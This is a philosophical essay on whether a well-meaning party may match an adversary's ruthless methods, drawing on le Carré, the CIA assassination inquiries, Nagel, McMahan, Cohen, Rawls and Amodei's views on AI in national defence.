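# Whether a benevolent actor may match an adversary's ruthless methods

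## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A recurring question in the ethics of war, espionage, law and politics is whether a party with good aims may use the methods of a ruthless opponent. In John le Carré's novel *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* (1963), Control, the head of a British intelligence service, tells one of his officers that a service "can't be less ruthless than the opposition simply because your government's policy is benevolent".

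### Control's claim and the novel's plot

Control says his service assumes that it will never be the aggressor. It does "disagreeable things" in defence, so that ordinary people can sleep safely, and occasionally it does "very wicked things". He then complains that people dishonestly compare their own side's ideals with the other side's methods. He says they should compare methods with methods and ideals with ideals, and he thinks the two sides' methods have become much the same since the war. Finally, he adds the remark that a benevolent policy is no reason to be gentler than the other side.

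Control claims only that good aims do not by themselves oblige a service to hold back further than its enemy does. He doesn't say that ruthless methods are right, and he has just called some of them wicked. His "can't" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a gentler service would lose, or that a service has no duty to be gentler, and he laughs and moves on without saying which. His rule that one must compare method with method also rules out the defence that a benevolent service would most like to use. Under that rule the two services come out equal, and nobody may cite the British government's benevolence to make a British killing look better than an East German one.

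His listener is Alec Leamas, who has just lost his last agent in East Germany to Hans-Dieter Mundt, a senior officer of the East German service. Control proposes to get rid of Mundt. Leamas agrees to pose as a defector and feed the East Germans evidence that Mundt works for London. The accusation turns out to be true, and the real purpose of the operation is to save Mundt from Fiedler, the head of East German counter-intelligence, who has begun to suspect him. To discredit Leamas's story in front of an East German tribunal, the British service uses Liz Gold, a young English Communist who loves Leamas and knows nothing of the plan. Leamas had asked Control to keep her out of it, and Control had replied, "Oh, quite, quite." Fiedler falls, Mundt survives, and Liz and Leamas die at the Berlin Wall.

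Le Carré answers Control by letting the ruthless operation succeed and showing whom it harms. Leamas even defends it to Liz, saying that spies will sacrifice good people and raise up evil ones, if they think they must, for the sake of "ordinary, crummy people like you and me". The writer Matti Friedman treats these lines as a key to le Carré's work. Le Carré was less forgiving than Leamas. Jacobin's *John le Carré Told the Truth About Cold War Espionage* (2020) quotes a foreword he wrote fifty years later, in which he heard "the same man" as Control explaining away the Iraq war and justifying torture. A plot built to make a point is weak evidence about real intelligence services, but two American documents show officials seriously considering the same question.

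### Two official answers

In July 1954 President Eisenhower asked Lieutenant General James Doolittle to lead a four-man panel on the CIA's covert activities, meaning operations abroad in which the American government hides its role. The panel's top-secret *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency*, delivered on 30 September and now known as the Doolittle Report, called for an organisation "if necessary, more ruthless than that employed by the enemy". The panel argued that the enemy was implacable and sought world domination by any means and at any cost. "There are no rules in such a game", it wrote, and the accepted norms of human conduct do not apply to it. The panel concluded that for the United States to survive, Americans had to rethink their ideas of "fair play" and learn to "subvert, sabotage and destroy" their enemies by better methods than the enemies used.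 It called this a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy" and thought that the public might one day have to understand and support it.

Control wanted a service no less ruthless than the other side, while the panel was willing to be more ruthless, though only "if necessary". The passage also contradicts itself, because if no norms applied to the contest, nothing in it could be repugnant. It appears in the introduction to a document whose declassified recommendations are mostly administrative, such as better recruits, stricter security clearances, regular polygraph tests and a simpler staff structure. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Covert Action Can Be Just* (1993) calls the conclusion exaggerated in retrospect. It adds that the communist threat became such a compelling rationale that most covert operations needed no more specific justification.

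Twenty-one years after the Doolittle report, a Senate committee under Frank Church examined some of the CIA's later actions in *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). In its *Findings and Conclusions*, the committee reported that American officials had initiated plots to kill Patrice Lumumba of the Congo and Fidel Castro of Cuba. Officials had also encouraged, or known about, coup plots that ended in the deaths of Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam and General René Schneider in Chile. No foreign leader died from a plot that Americans had initiated; the attempts on Castro failed, and the poison meant for Lumumba never reached him.

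The Church Committee then rejected, on three grounds, the defence that the Cold War had justified the plots. First, no imminent danger had made them necessary. Of the men in these cases, only Castro had ever posed a physical threat to the United States, and only during the missile crisis of 1962, two years after the attempts on him began. Second, the committee rejected "absolutely" the idea that the country should justify its actions by the standards of totalitarians, and wrote in its *Epilogue* that the United States "must not adopt the tactics of the enemy". Third, such operations almost always come to light, and the worst damage is to the public's confidence in its own government. The committee quoted the 1954 passage, granted that the Doolittle panel had not proposed assassination, and replied that Americans might injure themselves most by adopting such tactics.

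In February 1946, the diplomat George Kennan ended a telegram from Moscow by warning that the greatest danger for Americans in coping with Soviet communism was becoming like the people they were coping with. Air & Space Forces Magazine excerpts the telegram.

President Ford responded to the Senate findings in February 1976 with an order forbidding government employees to engage in political assassination, and later presidents issued similar orders, according to the National Security Archive. The committee's position on assassination thus became policy. Yet the arguments in the two documents conflict less than their best-known phrases suggest. Doolittle and his colleagues would be ruthless if it was necessary, and the committee's factual objection was that it was not, so a reader could accept both. Only the committee's objection of principle contradicts what the panel believed, and even there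 the committee did not renounce every harsh method. It declined to rule out support for dissidents trying to overthrow tyrants, while acknowledging that any coup carries some risk of assassination.

### Who does what to whom

A *benevolent actor* is a party whose aims are good, or one that sincerely, perhaps wrongly, believes they are. The Church Committee accepted that the people behind the assassination plots appeared to believe they were serving their country's best interests, but their sincerity does not show whether their aims were good. An *adversary* is an opponent or rival whose success the actor has moral reasons to prevent. It need not be a wartime enemy, or even malicious, because carelessness with other people's lives can be reason enough to want a rival to fail.

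A *harsh method* is one that would ordinarily be wrong because of what it does to people or the risk it puts on them, such as lying, blackmail, killing or gambling with a city's safety. The definition leaves open whether the method is wrong in a particular case, since that is the question in dispute. *Matching* means using a harsh method of the same kind as the adversary's because the adversary uses it. Two services that both forge passports are not matching each other if each would forge them anyway. Control's observation that the two sides' methods have become much the same describes a likeness but not its cause. A *third party*, such as Liz Gold, is someone whom a method harms or endangers and who took no part in the adversary's wrong.

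Any defence of a harsh method has to take into account who it harms. It may harm the adversary, as the CIA's poison pills would have if they had reached Castro. It may harm third parties. In 1970 President Nixon told the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, who had won a plurality in Chile's presidential election, from taking office. Chilean officers tried to kidnap General Schneider to set off a coup, and he died of his wounds. American officials had not wanted him dead, but the Church Committee held that they should have foreseen the risk. Or a method may put everyone at risk. In the opening chapter of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, Leamas asks the West German police at a Berlin crossing point whether they will fire to cover a man on the run. One of them says they can't, because their superiors have told them it would mean war. The police would have been aiming at a few border guards, but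 a war would have endangered people on both sides of the Wall who had no say in the decision.

A single method can cause all of these kinds of harm, and a defence that covers one may not cover the others. Castro's conduct may have weakened his own claim to protection, but it did not weaken Schneider's.

### Right, or merely forgivable

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish a *justification* from an *excuse*. Someone justifies an act by showing that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. For example, a driver might justify running a red light on the grounds that he was taking a dying passenger to hospital. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but shows that the doer is not to blame, for instance because he acted under a threat to his life or made a mistake that anyone might have made. The driver would have an excuse if he ran the light because his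 brakes failed without warning.

A justification can guide a choice in advance, and other people in the same position may rely on it too. An excuse affects only how an act is judged afterward, so a government deciding whether to poison someone gets no guidance from the thought that people will later understand the pressure it was under. The senators drew a similar distinction when they wrote that the atmosphere of the Cold War helped to explain the plots but did not justify them. Such an explanation might reduce the blame that individuals deserve, but the committee mostly left that question alone because it did not regard itself as a court.

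People who defend harsh methods often shift between excuse and justification. *Repugnant Philosophy* (Perry 1995) discusses essays by former CIA officers who suggest that their profession requires a specialised morality that would "excuse" them from certain ordinary constraints. This is not an excuse in the strict sense, because it denies that the constraints bind them at all. A starker example is a 1960 CIA message, found by the Church Committee, in which the chief of the agency's Africa Division recommended an agent for work in the Congo. The chief wrote that if the agent's case officer ordered an act that the world might think wrong, then for this man "it is right", and he would carry it out "without pangs of conscience". The message treats obedience to orders, which is at most an excuse, as a justification.

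### Results and duties

Arguments about justification also differ on what makes an act right. On a *consequentialist* view, the right act is the available one with the best expected results. On a *deontological* view (from the Greek for duty), some acts wrong a person even when they produce better results overall, so a good outcome does not always make an act right. In *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, intelligence work has a single moral law, that results justify it. Fiedler tells Leamas, in a line that Jacobin quotes alongside Control's speech, that the work of both their services rests on the theory that "the whole is more important than the individual".

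Suppose an operation will certainly kill one bystander and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing twenty deaths. The expected number of lives saved is 0.1 × 20 = 2, against one life lost. A consequentialist would approve if these were the only effects, but must also count the effects of exposure. If the operation is likely to become public, and the exposure will lead to two further deaths on average, the expected gain of one life becomes an expected loss of one. A deontologist will ask what entitles anyone to sacrifice the bystander for a one-in-ten chance of saving others. The committee's warning that such operations come to light is a consequentialist consideration, while its refusal to adopt totalitarian standards is deontological.

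Consequentialism condemns any cruelty that does more harm than good, and most deontologists allow exceptions to their rules, so the two views do not divide ruthless people from scrupulous ones. Perry holds that whoever makes an exception must show that it serves a more important principle, and that professional convenience is not enough. The philosopher Cécile Fabre rejects Kant's blanket condemnation of espionage as an "infernal art". On her view, which All Souls College's *Espionage* (2026) summarises, spying is justified only insofar as it protects people from violations of their fundamental rights, and within that limit deception can be a duty. In her example on OUPblog, a government is about to bomb a building that may house the computers of either a weapons programme or a health service. The government owes it to the people who would suffer to send spies to find out which. A duty to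 other people can thus require a method that is harsh by ordinary standards.

### Five justifications

Control's speech and the Doolittle panel's introduction combine several defences without distinguishing them. A benevolent actor can offer five distinct justifications for a harsh method.

- *Good aim*: the end is valuable enough to make the means to it permissible.
- *Tu quoque*, Latin for "you too": the adversary does the same thing, so the act is no worse than what the accuser does or accepts.
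- *Reciprocity*: one side's duty to keep a rule depends on the other side's keeping it, so the adversary's breach releases the actor from the rule.
- *Necessity*: a normally wrong act is permissible when it is the only way to prevent a much greater harm.
- *Replacement*: one may do a harmful thing because someone worse would otherwise do it.

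## Whether a good aim permits the adversary's methods

The main argument against the good-aim justification has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A harsh method wrongs people by what it does to them.
2. Their claim against that treatment does not depend on the further aim of whoever inflicts it.
3. So a good aim alone does not remove the wrong.

A person has a *claim* against some treatment when others owe it to them not to inflict it. A *further aim* is whatever the person inflicting it hopes to gain beyond the treatment itself, such as victory in a war. When a secret service blackmails a clerk, he loses his privacy and his freedom to refuse, whether the service works for a democracy or a dictatorship.

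The argument shows only that a good cause does not by itself make an act permissible. The act might not wrong the victim for some other reason, such as his consent or the fact that he is attacking someone. It might also be right on balance even though it wrongs someone.

### Nagel on what one does to people

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended both premises in *War and Massacre* (1972), which he wrote during the Vietnam War. He contrasts two kinds of moral reason. Utilitarianism, the most familiar form of consequentialism, gives priority to what will happen. What he calls absolutism gives priority to what one is doing, and it forbids some acts, such as murder and torture, whatever the benefit. Absolutists may still pursue good results by any means it doesn't forbid. But they can't justify one murder by saying it prevents several others, because each person's duty is to avoid murder,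 not to minimise the number of murders.

Nagel thinks a principle about hostility underlies the prohibitions. Anyone who treats a person as an enemy must be able to point to something about that person that makes the treatment fitting. In his main example, a candidate is convinced that his opponent is an unscrupulous demagogue whose victory would be a disaster, and that ordinary campaigning will not stop him. The candidate could blackmail the demagogue over his wife's alcoholism, send supporters to flatten the tyres of the other side's voters on election day, stuff the ballot boxes, or have the demagogue assassinated. Nagel grants that there are ordinary objections, for example that some of these methods are illegal and may backfire. He also objects that none of the methods is directed at what makes the demagogue worth opposing, and that the blackmail and the flattened tyres only exploit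 points where he is vulnerable.

To explain why a good aim does not answer the victim's claim, Nagel considers what one could say to the victim's face. A rescuer who leaves a man on a sinking ship can tell him that she has to save the others. A soldier can say "It's either you or me" to an enemy he is bayoneting. But Nagel thinks nobody could really tell a prisoner that his fingernails have to be pulled out to get his confederates' names, or tell the people of Hiroshima that they have to be burned to give their government an incentive to surrender. Those explanations cite what the treatment will achieve for others, not a threat that the victim poses.

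Nagel calls this a tentative effort and anticipates the obvious reply that a utilitarian would willingly give the people of Hiroshima that explanation, if the numbers justified the bombing, and would expect a reasonable victim to accept it. He answers that treating someone horribly puts you in a special relation to him, and that you may have to defend the treatment by features of that relation. This won't persuade a reader who doesn't already feel the difference, since it restates the second premise more than it proves it. The face-to-face test is good at showing how odd the good-aim justification sounds to the victim.

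### Where the premises are weaker

The claim that a harsh method wrongs people by what it does to them is firm for torture and murder, but less so for methods that only endanger people. Nagel discusses an air attack on a village of a hundred people, twenty of whom the attackers believe are guerrillas. The attackers can describe the other deaths as a side effect of bombing the area where the guerrillas are. In Catholic moral theology, the *doctrine of double effect* sometimes permits a harm that one foresees but does not intend as an end or a means. Nagel thinks its verdict here depends too much on how one describes the bombing. He prefers a simpler test, which separates what an agent does to people from what happens to them as a result of his act. By this test, the bombers slaughter the villagers, but a doctor who gives the only dose of a medicine to one of two patients does not kill the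 other.

A gamble with a city's safety falls somewhere between the bombers' case and the doctor's. If the gamble succeeds, nobody is hurt, and it's hard to say what the gambler has done to any particular resident. He has still risked their safety without asking them, which seems enough to give them a complaint. But their complaint is weaker than a torture victim's and gets weaker as the risk falls, so a critic of risky methods has to say how much risk it takes to wrong a person.

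The second premise also has an exception. When a surgeon cuts someone open, her aim matters a great deal to whether she wrongs him, because she is acting for his own good and ordinarily with his agreement. An interrogator cannot use this defence, because he hurts the prisoner for someone else's sake.

A more common complaint is that absolutists are self-indulgent, because a leader who refuses to give a terrible order keeps his own hands clean while other people die. Nagel replies that murder can stain a person only if there is already something wrong with murder, so the stain cannot be the basic reason against it. He also argues that nobody could justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity, because acting justifiably preserves it. These arguments rebut the charge of self-indulgence, but they do less to address the deaths that result from the leader's refusal. Nagel concedes that when the consequences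 of refusing are bad enough, a person may face a choice in which every course is wrong.

### The consequentialist reply

For a consequentialist, aims matter because they change outcomes. Suppose a method kills 100 people and raises its user's chance of winning a war by five percentage points, and that victory for the better side would save 10,000 lives compared with its defeat. If the better side uses the method, it can expect to save 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 lives and kill 100 people, a net gain of 400 lives. If the worse side uses it, the better side's chance of winning falls by five points, and the expected loss is 500 + 100 = 600 lives. A consequentialist therefore approves of the first use and condemns the second, even though the method and the number of people it kills are the same.

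The reply is a serious challenge to Nagel, but it doesn't show that a good aim is a sufficient justification. The gain of 400 comes from the effect on the war and from what victory would bring. A well-meaning government whose method fails has killed 100 people for nothing. So consequentialists have their own reason to accept that a good aim alone is not enough, since they treat the aim only as evidence about results. They disagree with Nagel about cases where a good aim does produce good results. He thinks the victims in those cases still have a complaint that the results do not remove.

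Nagel also raises the practical worry that once officials allow calculations of this kind, speculation about future freedom, peace and prosperity will ease their consciences over "a certain number of charred babies". The example has the same weakness, because its 100 deaths are certain while the 10,000 lives are a forecast by people who want to use the method.

### Buckley's old ladies

During the Cold War, American conservatives often heard that the United States and the Soviet Union were morally equivalent because both built weapons and meddled abroad. William F. Buckley, the founder of the magazine *National Review*, famously replied that if one man pushes an old lady into the path of a bus and another pushes an old lady out of its path, it would be absurd to denounce them both as men who push old ladies around. *Things Worth Remembering* (Murray, 2024) places this reply in a 1988 speech.

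Buckley was right about the comparison he was attacking. The phrase "pushes old ladies around" leaves out everything that matters about the two pushes. Someone who follows Control's advice to compare methods with methods should describe them fully enough to include what happens to the people they are used on. Described that way, the two pushes are different acts, because one saves the woman's life and the other endangers it. The rescuer can explain himself to her directly, in the way Nagel describes, and she will probably thank him.

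To test whether a good aim justifies an act, we need an example in which the act stays the same and only the aim changes. Suppose a third man pushes an old lady under the bus so that her body will stop it before it hits a group of schoolchildren. His aim is admirable, but he has done to her exactly what the murderer did. Buckley's example doesn't show that his aim justifies the push, because the two men in it do different things.

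The columnist Jonah Goldberg, in *When push comes to torture* (2006), retold the story to defend the CIA's harsh treatment of captured terrorists against critics who compared George W. Bush's America with Stalin's Russia. Goldberg wrote that many decent Americans understood that "abuse intended to foil a murder plot" was different. It may well be, but the aim is not the only difference. A prisoner who helped to plan the murder has done something that bears on how others may treat him. If the interrogators have arrested the wrong man, they still intend to foil a murder plot, but few people would say that this entitles them to hurt him.

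### Soldiers on the right and wrong sides

The second premise is harder to defend in war, because many people believe that the justice of a war affects who may kill in it. The philosopher Michael Walzer denied this in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). His doctrine of the *moral equality of combatants* holds that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight one another whatever their cause, so long as they commit no war crimes. Walzer blames an unjust war on the leaders who chose it, since ordinary soldiers have little say in that choice and are in a poor position to judge it. International humanitarian law likewise applies the same rules to both sides.

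Nagel reaches a similar position by interpreting "innocent", in the ban on killing the innocent, as "currently harmless". On this reading, a reluctant conscript driving a tank towards you is a legitimate target even if he wishes you no harm, but a hairdresser in an enemy city is not, even if he supports his government's evil policies.

Since the mid-2000s the philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that this equality is a mistake and that the just side may use force that the unjust side may not. People who defend themselves against an aggressor have done nothing to give up their claim not to be killed, so the aggressor's soldiers wrong them by killing them. Those soldiers are like an armed robber, who does not gain a right to shoot a bank guard when the guard draws his gun. In McMahan's view, people who are responsible for an unjust threat become *liable* to defensive force, which means that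 they lose their claim against it and a defender does not wrong them by using it.

This is probably the best philosophical support for the idea that the good side may do more, but it only permits harming people who are liable. The defenders' permission comes from what the attackers have done. A child in the enemy's capital has done nothing of the kind, and neither had Liz Gold when the British service used her. If defenders bomb a munitions factory and expect to kill some of its neighbours, they need a separate justification, because the neighbours have not lost their claim not to be killed. They might argue, for instance, that the deaths are a side effect and few compared with the lives they will save. Soldiers who wrongly believe that they are resisting aggression may have an excuse, but their mistake does not make the people they kill liable.

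McMahan's account has the awkward consequence that some civilians who bear heavy responsibility for an unjust war might lose part of their protection, because it bases liability on responsibility rather than military status. Nagel would protect these civilians as harmless. McMahan's view could therefore permit more targets, but only among people who helped cause the wrong.

The public seems less careful about the limit. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2019 that most Americans agreed with McMahan's side of the dispute, and that many were also willing to let a war crime against non-combatants go unpunished if the soldiers who committed it were fighting a just war. Liability cannot justify this extension to third parties. Walzer cautioned that differently worded questions might have produced different answers, so the survey is better evidence that people make this mistake than of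 how many do.

Most philosophers who reject the moral equality of combatants still want the law to treat both sides alike, for practical reasons. For example, if the law gave extra permissions to the just side, both sides would claim them.

### When both sides think they are the better one

Suppose a rule allows the better side in a conflict to use a harsh method, and each side in every conflict sincerely believes it is the better one. In a hundred conflicts, two hundred parties will invoke the rule. At most a hundred of them will be right, because two opponents can't each be better than the other. If neither side is better in twenty of the conflicts, only eighty of the two hundred will be right.

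Let *G* be the average good done by a party that invokes the rule correctly, and *H* the average harm done by one that invokes it wrongly. If each of 100 conflicts has one right and one wrong user, the rule's net effect is 100*G* − 100*H*, which is positive only if *G* is greater than *H*. If neither side is better in twenty of those conflicts, both sides invoke the rule wrongly in those twenty. The net effect is then 80*G* − 120*H*, which is positive only if *G* is greater than 1.5*H*.

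In the earlier example, *G* was 400 lives and *H* was 600, so the rule results in a net loss of 200 lives per conflict. More generally, let *B* be the value of the shift in the war and *C* the number of victims. The right user does *B* − *C* of good, and the wrong user does *B* + *C* of harm. When both use the method, the two shifts cancel and the victims of both remain, a loss of 2*C*. A rule that both sides follow can therefore do more good than harm only if something breaks the symmetry, for example if the method works much better for the right user.

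Defenders of harsh methods can fairly reply that ruthless adversaries don't wait for a rule to permit them, so the harm they would have done anyway should not count against the rule. Suppose only a fraction *q* of the parties in the wrong use the method because the rule permits it. With one right and one wrong party per conflict, the condition becomes *G* > *qH*. With the figures above, the rule does more good than harm as long as *q* is below two-thirds. The calculation is therefore a strong objection when the opponent is sincere and would otherwise hold back, but a weak one when he would use the method anyway.

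A government might also say that it isn't a random member of the two hundred, because it has evidence that it is the better side. If the probability that it's right is *p*, and it would do 400 lives' worth of good if right and 600 of harm if wrong, it should go ahead only when 400*p* is greater than 600(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 0.6. Some governments have far exceeded that threshold, as Britain did against Nazi Germany. But a mistaken government may feel just as certain, so a government can't rely on its officials' sincerity and needs evidence that would look different if it were wrong.

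Sometimes there is no clear fact about which side is better. *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* (Dudai 2023), a sociologically minded critique of Fabre's defence of spying, argues that the defence assumes intelligence agencies that protect a clearly superior order at home. Dudai points to conflicts such as those in Northern Ireland and the occupied Palestinian territories, where the state's legitimacy is itself in dispute. An agency there may recruit informers to prevent unjust attacks on civilians while taking part in unjust oppression of the same population. It can be right about the attacks but wrong about the larger conflict, and a rule for "the better side" does not specify which of these counts.

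### Distrusting one's own verdict

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, gives a reason why people tend to get this judgment wrong in their own favour. He thinks of himself as "running on hostile hardware", because people may believe they are acting for the good of others when evolved tendencies will turn the action to their own advantage. He conjectures that humans evolved to begin revolutions believing they are morally superior to corrupt rulers, and to end them corrupted by power, without ever having planned it. If so, a person's honest conviction that everyone would benefit from his seizing power is poor evidence that they would.

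Yudkowsky does not reject consequentialism. He accepts that an artificial intelligence with no built-in tendency to corruption could be right to kill one person to save others, but he refuses to do the same himself because no human could have the certainty that the example requires. He proposes that people adopt rules against the kinds of acts they tend to deceive themselves into justifying, and keep those rules even when breaking them seems right.

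The evolutionary story is speculative, but the advice depends only on the weaker claim that people judge leniently when they stand to gain. Yudkowsky argues that demanding more evidence before acting may not correct for this leniency, because the correction may suffer from the same bias. A government that must be 60 per cent sure that it is the better side will usually convince itself that it is that sure.

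But this distrust could justify inaction just as easily. People also have selfish reasons to hold back, such as fear, comfort and a wish to be liked. Someone who refuses to hide a refugee from the police because "it is wrong to lie" may be protecting himself, and a government that stays out of a war on principle may be protecting its trade. If sincere moral conviction is unreliable when it favours a harsh act, there seems little reason to trust it when it favours doing nothing.

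It helps to ask who benefits from the judgment that ruthless methods are justified. Someone who planned to kill Hitler in 1942 could expect torture and death if the Gestapo caught him, so self-interest probably didn't drive his judgment. The CIA officers who plotted against Castro ran much smaller personal risks, and success would have helped their agency. But this test is not sufficient, because fanatics also accept death for a cause. A government can do better by giving the decision to people who gain nothing from either answer, though secrecy often prevents that.

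Yudkowsky is unwilling to make the distrust absolute. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs boarded the ferry *Hydro* to sink a shipment of heavy water on its way to the German atomic programme. A watchman found them but let them stay when they told him they were escaping the Gestapo. They left without warning him about the bomb, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely would not have built an atomic weapon anyway, but still writes that he cannot say a word against what the saboteurs did. If the case is an exception, it must be because of the danger they believed they were averting, since many people have had equally good aims without being justified in sinking a ferry.

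### Methods that destroy the aim

Some methods damage what their users are trying to protect, which gives even a pure consequentialist a reason to refuse them. Dudai accepts that an intelligence service may sometimes deceive or pressure people into informing, but he argues that doing so on a large scale can prolong a conflict, even though each recruitment may look defensible on its own. Armed groups kill suspected informers, so recruiting more people leads to more deaths, including those of people wrongly suspected. Ordinary residents stop talking to the police for fear of looking like informers, and accusations of betrayal continue to poison politics after the fighting ends. Dudai grants that informers have often saved lives, and he argues from cases without measuring whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

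In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (26 January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a general rule against such self-defeating methods. He wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". But he also thinks that, at some level, the only way to answer autocratic threats is to match and outclass them militarily.

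The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools that worry Amodei most: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI strategic advisers, which he likens to a "virtual Bismarck". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home without exception.

The rule gives a clear answer in those two cases because the harm doesn't depend on a forecast. People object to autocracy in large part because the state watches its citizens and manipulates what they believe. A democracy that did both to keep autocracy out would already have much of what it feared. The rule also goes further than existing law. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could turn the recordings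 into a picture of each citizen's loyalties. He would support new civil-liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

The rule is far more permissive abroad. The Decoder notes that Amodei regards the same tools as legitimate against autocracies and wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Yet he also argues that large-scale surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as crimes against humanity, and he does not say precisely where an information campaign against a foreign government becomes an attack on the minds of its people. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his case for arming the United States against China strange, since he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their own government's AI. This objection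 is not decisive, because weakening an oppressive government might help the people it oppresses. But those people are third parties, and their claim not to be manipulated does not depend on whether manipulating them would make America more autocratic, so a democracy also needs a rule about what it may do to others.

Even at home, a method can stay within the rule and still have effects that the rule's author would not want. Anthropic has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplies its Claude models to classified networks through partners. One partner is the data company Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants. The Decoder says that this does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but warns that his products could still strengthen autocracy in the United States.

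The rule is harder to apply to fully autonomous weapons, as Amodei acknowledges, and Anthropic later fell into a dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models. Resemblance to the adversary is a poor guide here, since democratic and autocratic armies already have similar tanks, and the tanks do not make a democracy less free. Autonomous weapons might, because they could remove a check that armies have always provided. A ruler needs thousands of soldiers to obey before he can turn an army on his own people, and some of them may refuse. Amodei's main fear is too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

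Whether such weapons make a democracy more like its adversaries therefore depends on who controls them and who can stop them. Amodei calls for great caution and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might share oversight, but he does not say how many people should have to agree before the weapons fire. Two officials could accept his rule and still disagree about the same drones. One might support them because Ukraine or Taiwan needs defending, while the other might oppose them because only the five people at the controls would have to agree.

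## Whether it matters that the adversary does the same

People who use harsh methods often defend them by pointing to the kind of similarity Control saw between the two services. Someone who replies "you too" may be drawing any of three conclusions from that similarity.

- *Rebuttal*: you do it too, so your criticism is false.
- *Silencing*: you do it too, so you may not criticise me.
- *Licence*: you do it too, so I may do it.

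Answering a criticism with "you do it too", or tu quoque, is a fallacy. A doctor who smokes can correctly tell a patient that smoking causes cancer. *Between show-trials and Utopia* (2019), a study of tu quoque in international courts, classes it as a fallacy of relevance because it attacks the critic's hypocrisy without addressing whether the criticism is true. A critic's conduct matters a little when his word is the only evidence. If the doctor warns patients off a drug that he takes every morning, they may wonder whether he believes the warning. But nobody needs an enemy minister's word to know that bombing a town kills people, so his own side's bombing doesn't undermine his criticism.

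Silencing can succeed because it attacks only the critic's *standing*, the right to blame or complain. A husband who is having an affair is in no position to rebuke his wife for hers, and she can tell him so without claiming that hers was all right. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace's explanation is that a hypocrite fails to treat people as equals, since he shields himself from the blame he directs at others. This suggests that the husband could recover his standing by admitting his own affair, ending it, and blaming himself as readily as he blames her.

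An adversary who uses the same methods lacks standing to condemn them, but this does not make the methods permissible. Suppose a secret service tortures a prisoner, and both a rival service that also tortures and a bishop who has never hurt anyone condemn it. Only the bishop has standing to do so. If a critic's lack of standing made the torture permissible, the same act would be permissible when the rival complained and wrong when the bishop did. But whether the torture is permissible depends on what the torturer does to the prisoner, not on who complains.

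Silencing is therefore less useful to a benevolent actor than it looks. The people who ask a democracy to justify its methods are mostly its own citizens, its allies, its courts and the people it has harmed. It can't accuse these critics of using the same methods, only point out that its adversary does. The senators on the Church Committee, for example, had not tried to poison anyone, so they could reply that the adversary's conduct did not answer their criticism.

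### Cohen and Rawls on who may complain

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen did not defend Palestinian attacks, but asked whether an Israeli ambassador had the standing to condemn them. He started from a BBC radio interview of May 2003 in which Zvi Shtauber, Israel's ambassador to Britain, condemned the attacks. Shtauber allowed that the Palestinians had some legitimate grievances, but said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians, and that attacks on soldiers would be a different matter.

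Cohen described two ways of silencing a critic. One is to say that the critic has done something similar or worse, which is called tu quoque. The other is to say that the critic shares responsibility for the act he condemns, for example by ordering it, supplying the means or leaving the doer no reasonable alternative. A gang leader who sends his driver on a robbery can't reproach him for it, even if the leader has never driven a getaway car. Cohen thought Israel was open to both charges. It had killed many civilians itself and, in his view, had helped to cause the Palestinians' grievance while denying them other effective ways to pursue it.

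Both charges rest on disputed facts. The ambassador could answer that Israeli forces did not aim at civilians, so their killings were different in kind, and that Palestinian groups had alternatives to bombing buses. The charge of shared responsibility is also easy to abuse, since almost anyone who starts a fight can claim that the other side left him no choice. A later paper, also called *Casting the first stone*, applies Cohen's test to Cohen himself and argues that he had no standing to condemn Israel because his condemnation was groundless and motivated by anger. People can keep challenging each other's standing in this way indefinitely without settling whether the original attacks were wrong.

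In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls considers what a tolerant society owes to an intolerant religious sect, one that rejects the principle of equal liberty. He holds that the sect has no right to complain if others deny it equal liberty, because a complaint must appeal to a principle that both parties accept. The sect differs slightly from a hypocrite, who accepts the rule he breaks.

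Rawls then asks separately whether tolerant people may suppress the sect. Even if its members have no right to complain, others may object, since denying anyone equal liberty without sufficient reason is unjust. The tolerant may restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Otherwise they should leave it alone, partly because living under free institutions may gradually persuade its members to accept tolerance.

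### A bombs B's towns, and B bombs A's

Suppose country A bombs the towns of country B and kills 2,000 residents. B then bombs A's towns and kills 1,500. A's foreign minister calls B's raids an atrocity, and B's foreign minister replies, "You did the same to us."

B's minister is wrong if he means that the raids were not an atrocity, because A's record has no bearing on what happened to the 1,500. But he may mean that A's government has no business complaining, and he would be right about that. A's ministers ordered the same thing and have neither stopped nor repudiated it, so they can't in good faith appeal to a rule against bombing towns.

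But the 1,500 were not A's government. Suppose they included a seven-year-old girl, a nurse who had marched against the war, and a man who had cheered the raids on B. The girl and the nurse had done nothing to weaken their claim not to be killed, and B's raids wronged them just as A's raids wronged the people in B's towns. If the man had survived, he would have had little standing to complain about B's pilots. Yet B may not kill someone for an opinion, so a person can lose the standing to complain about a wrong and still have the claim that the wrong violates.

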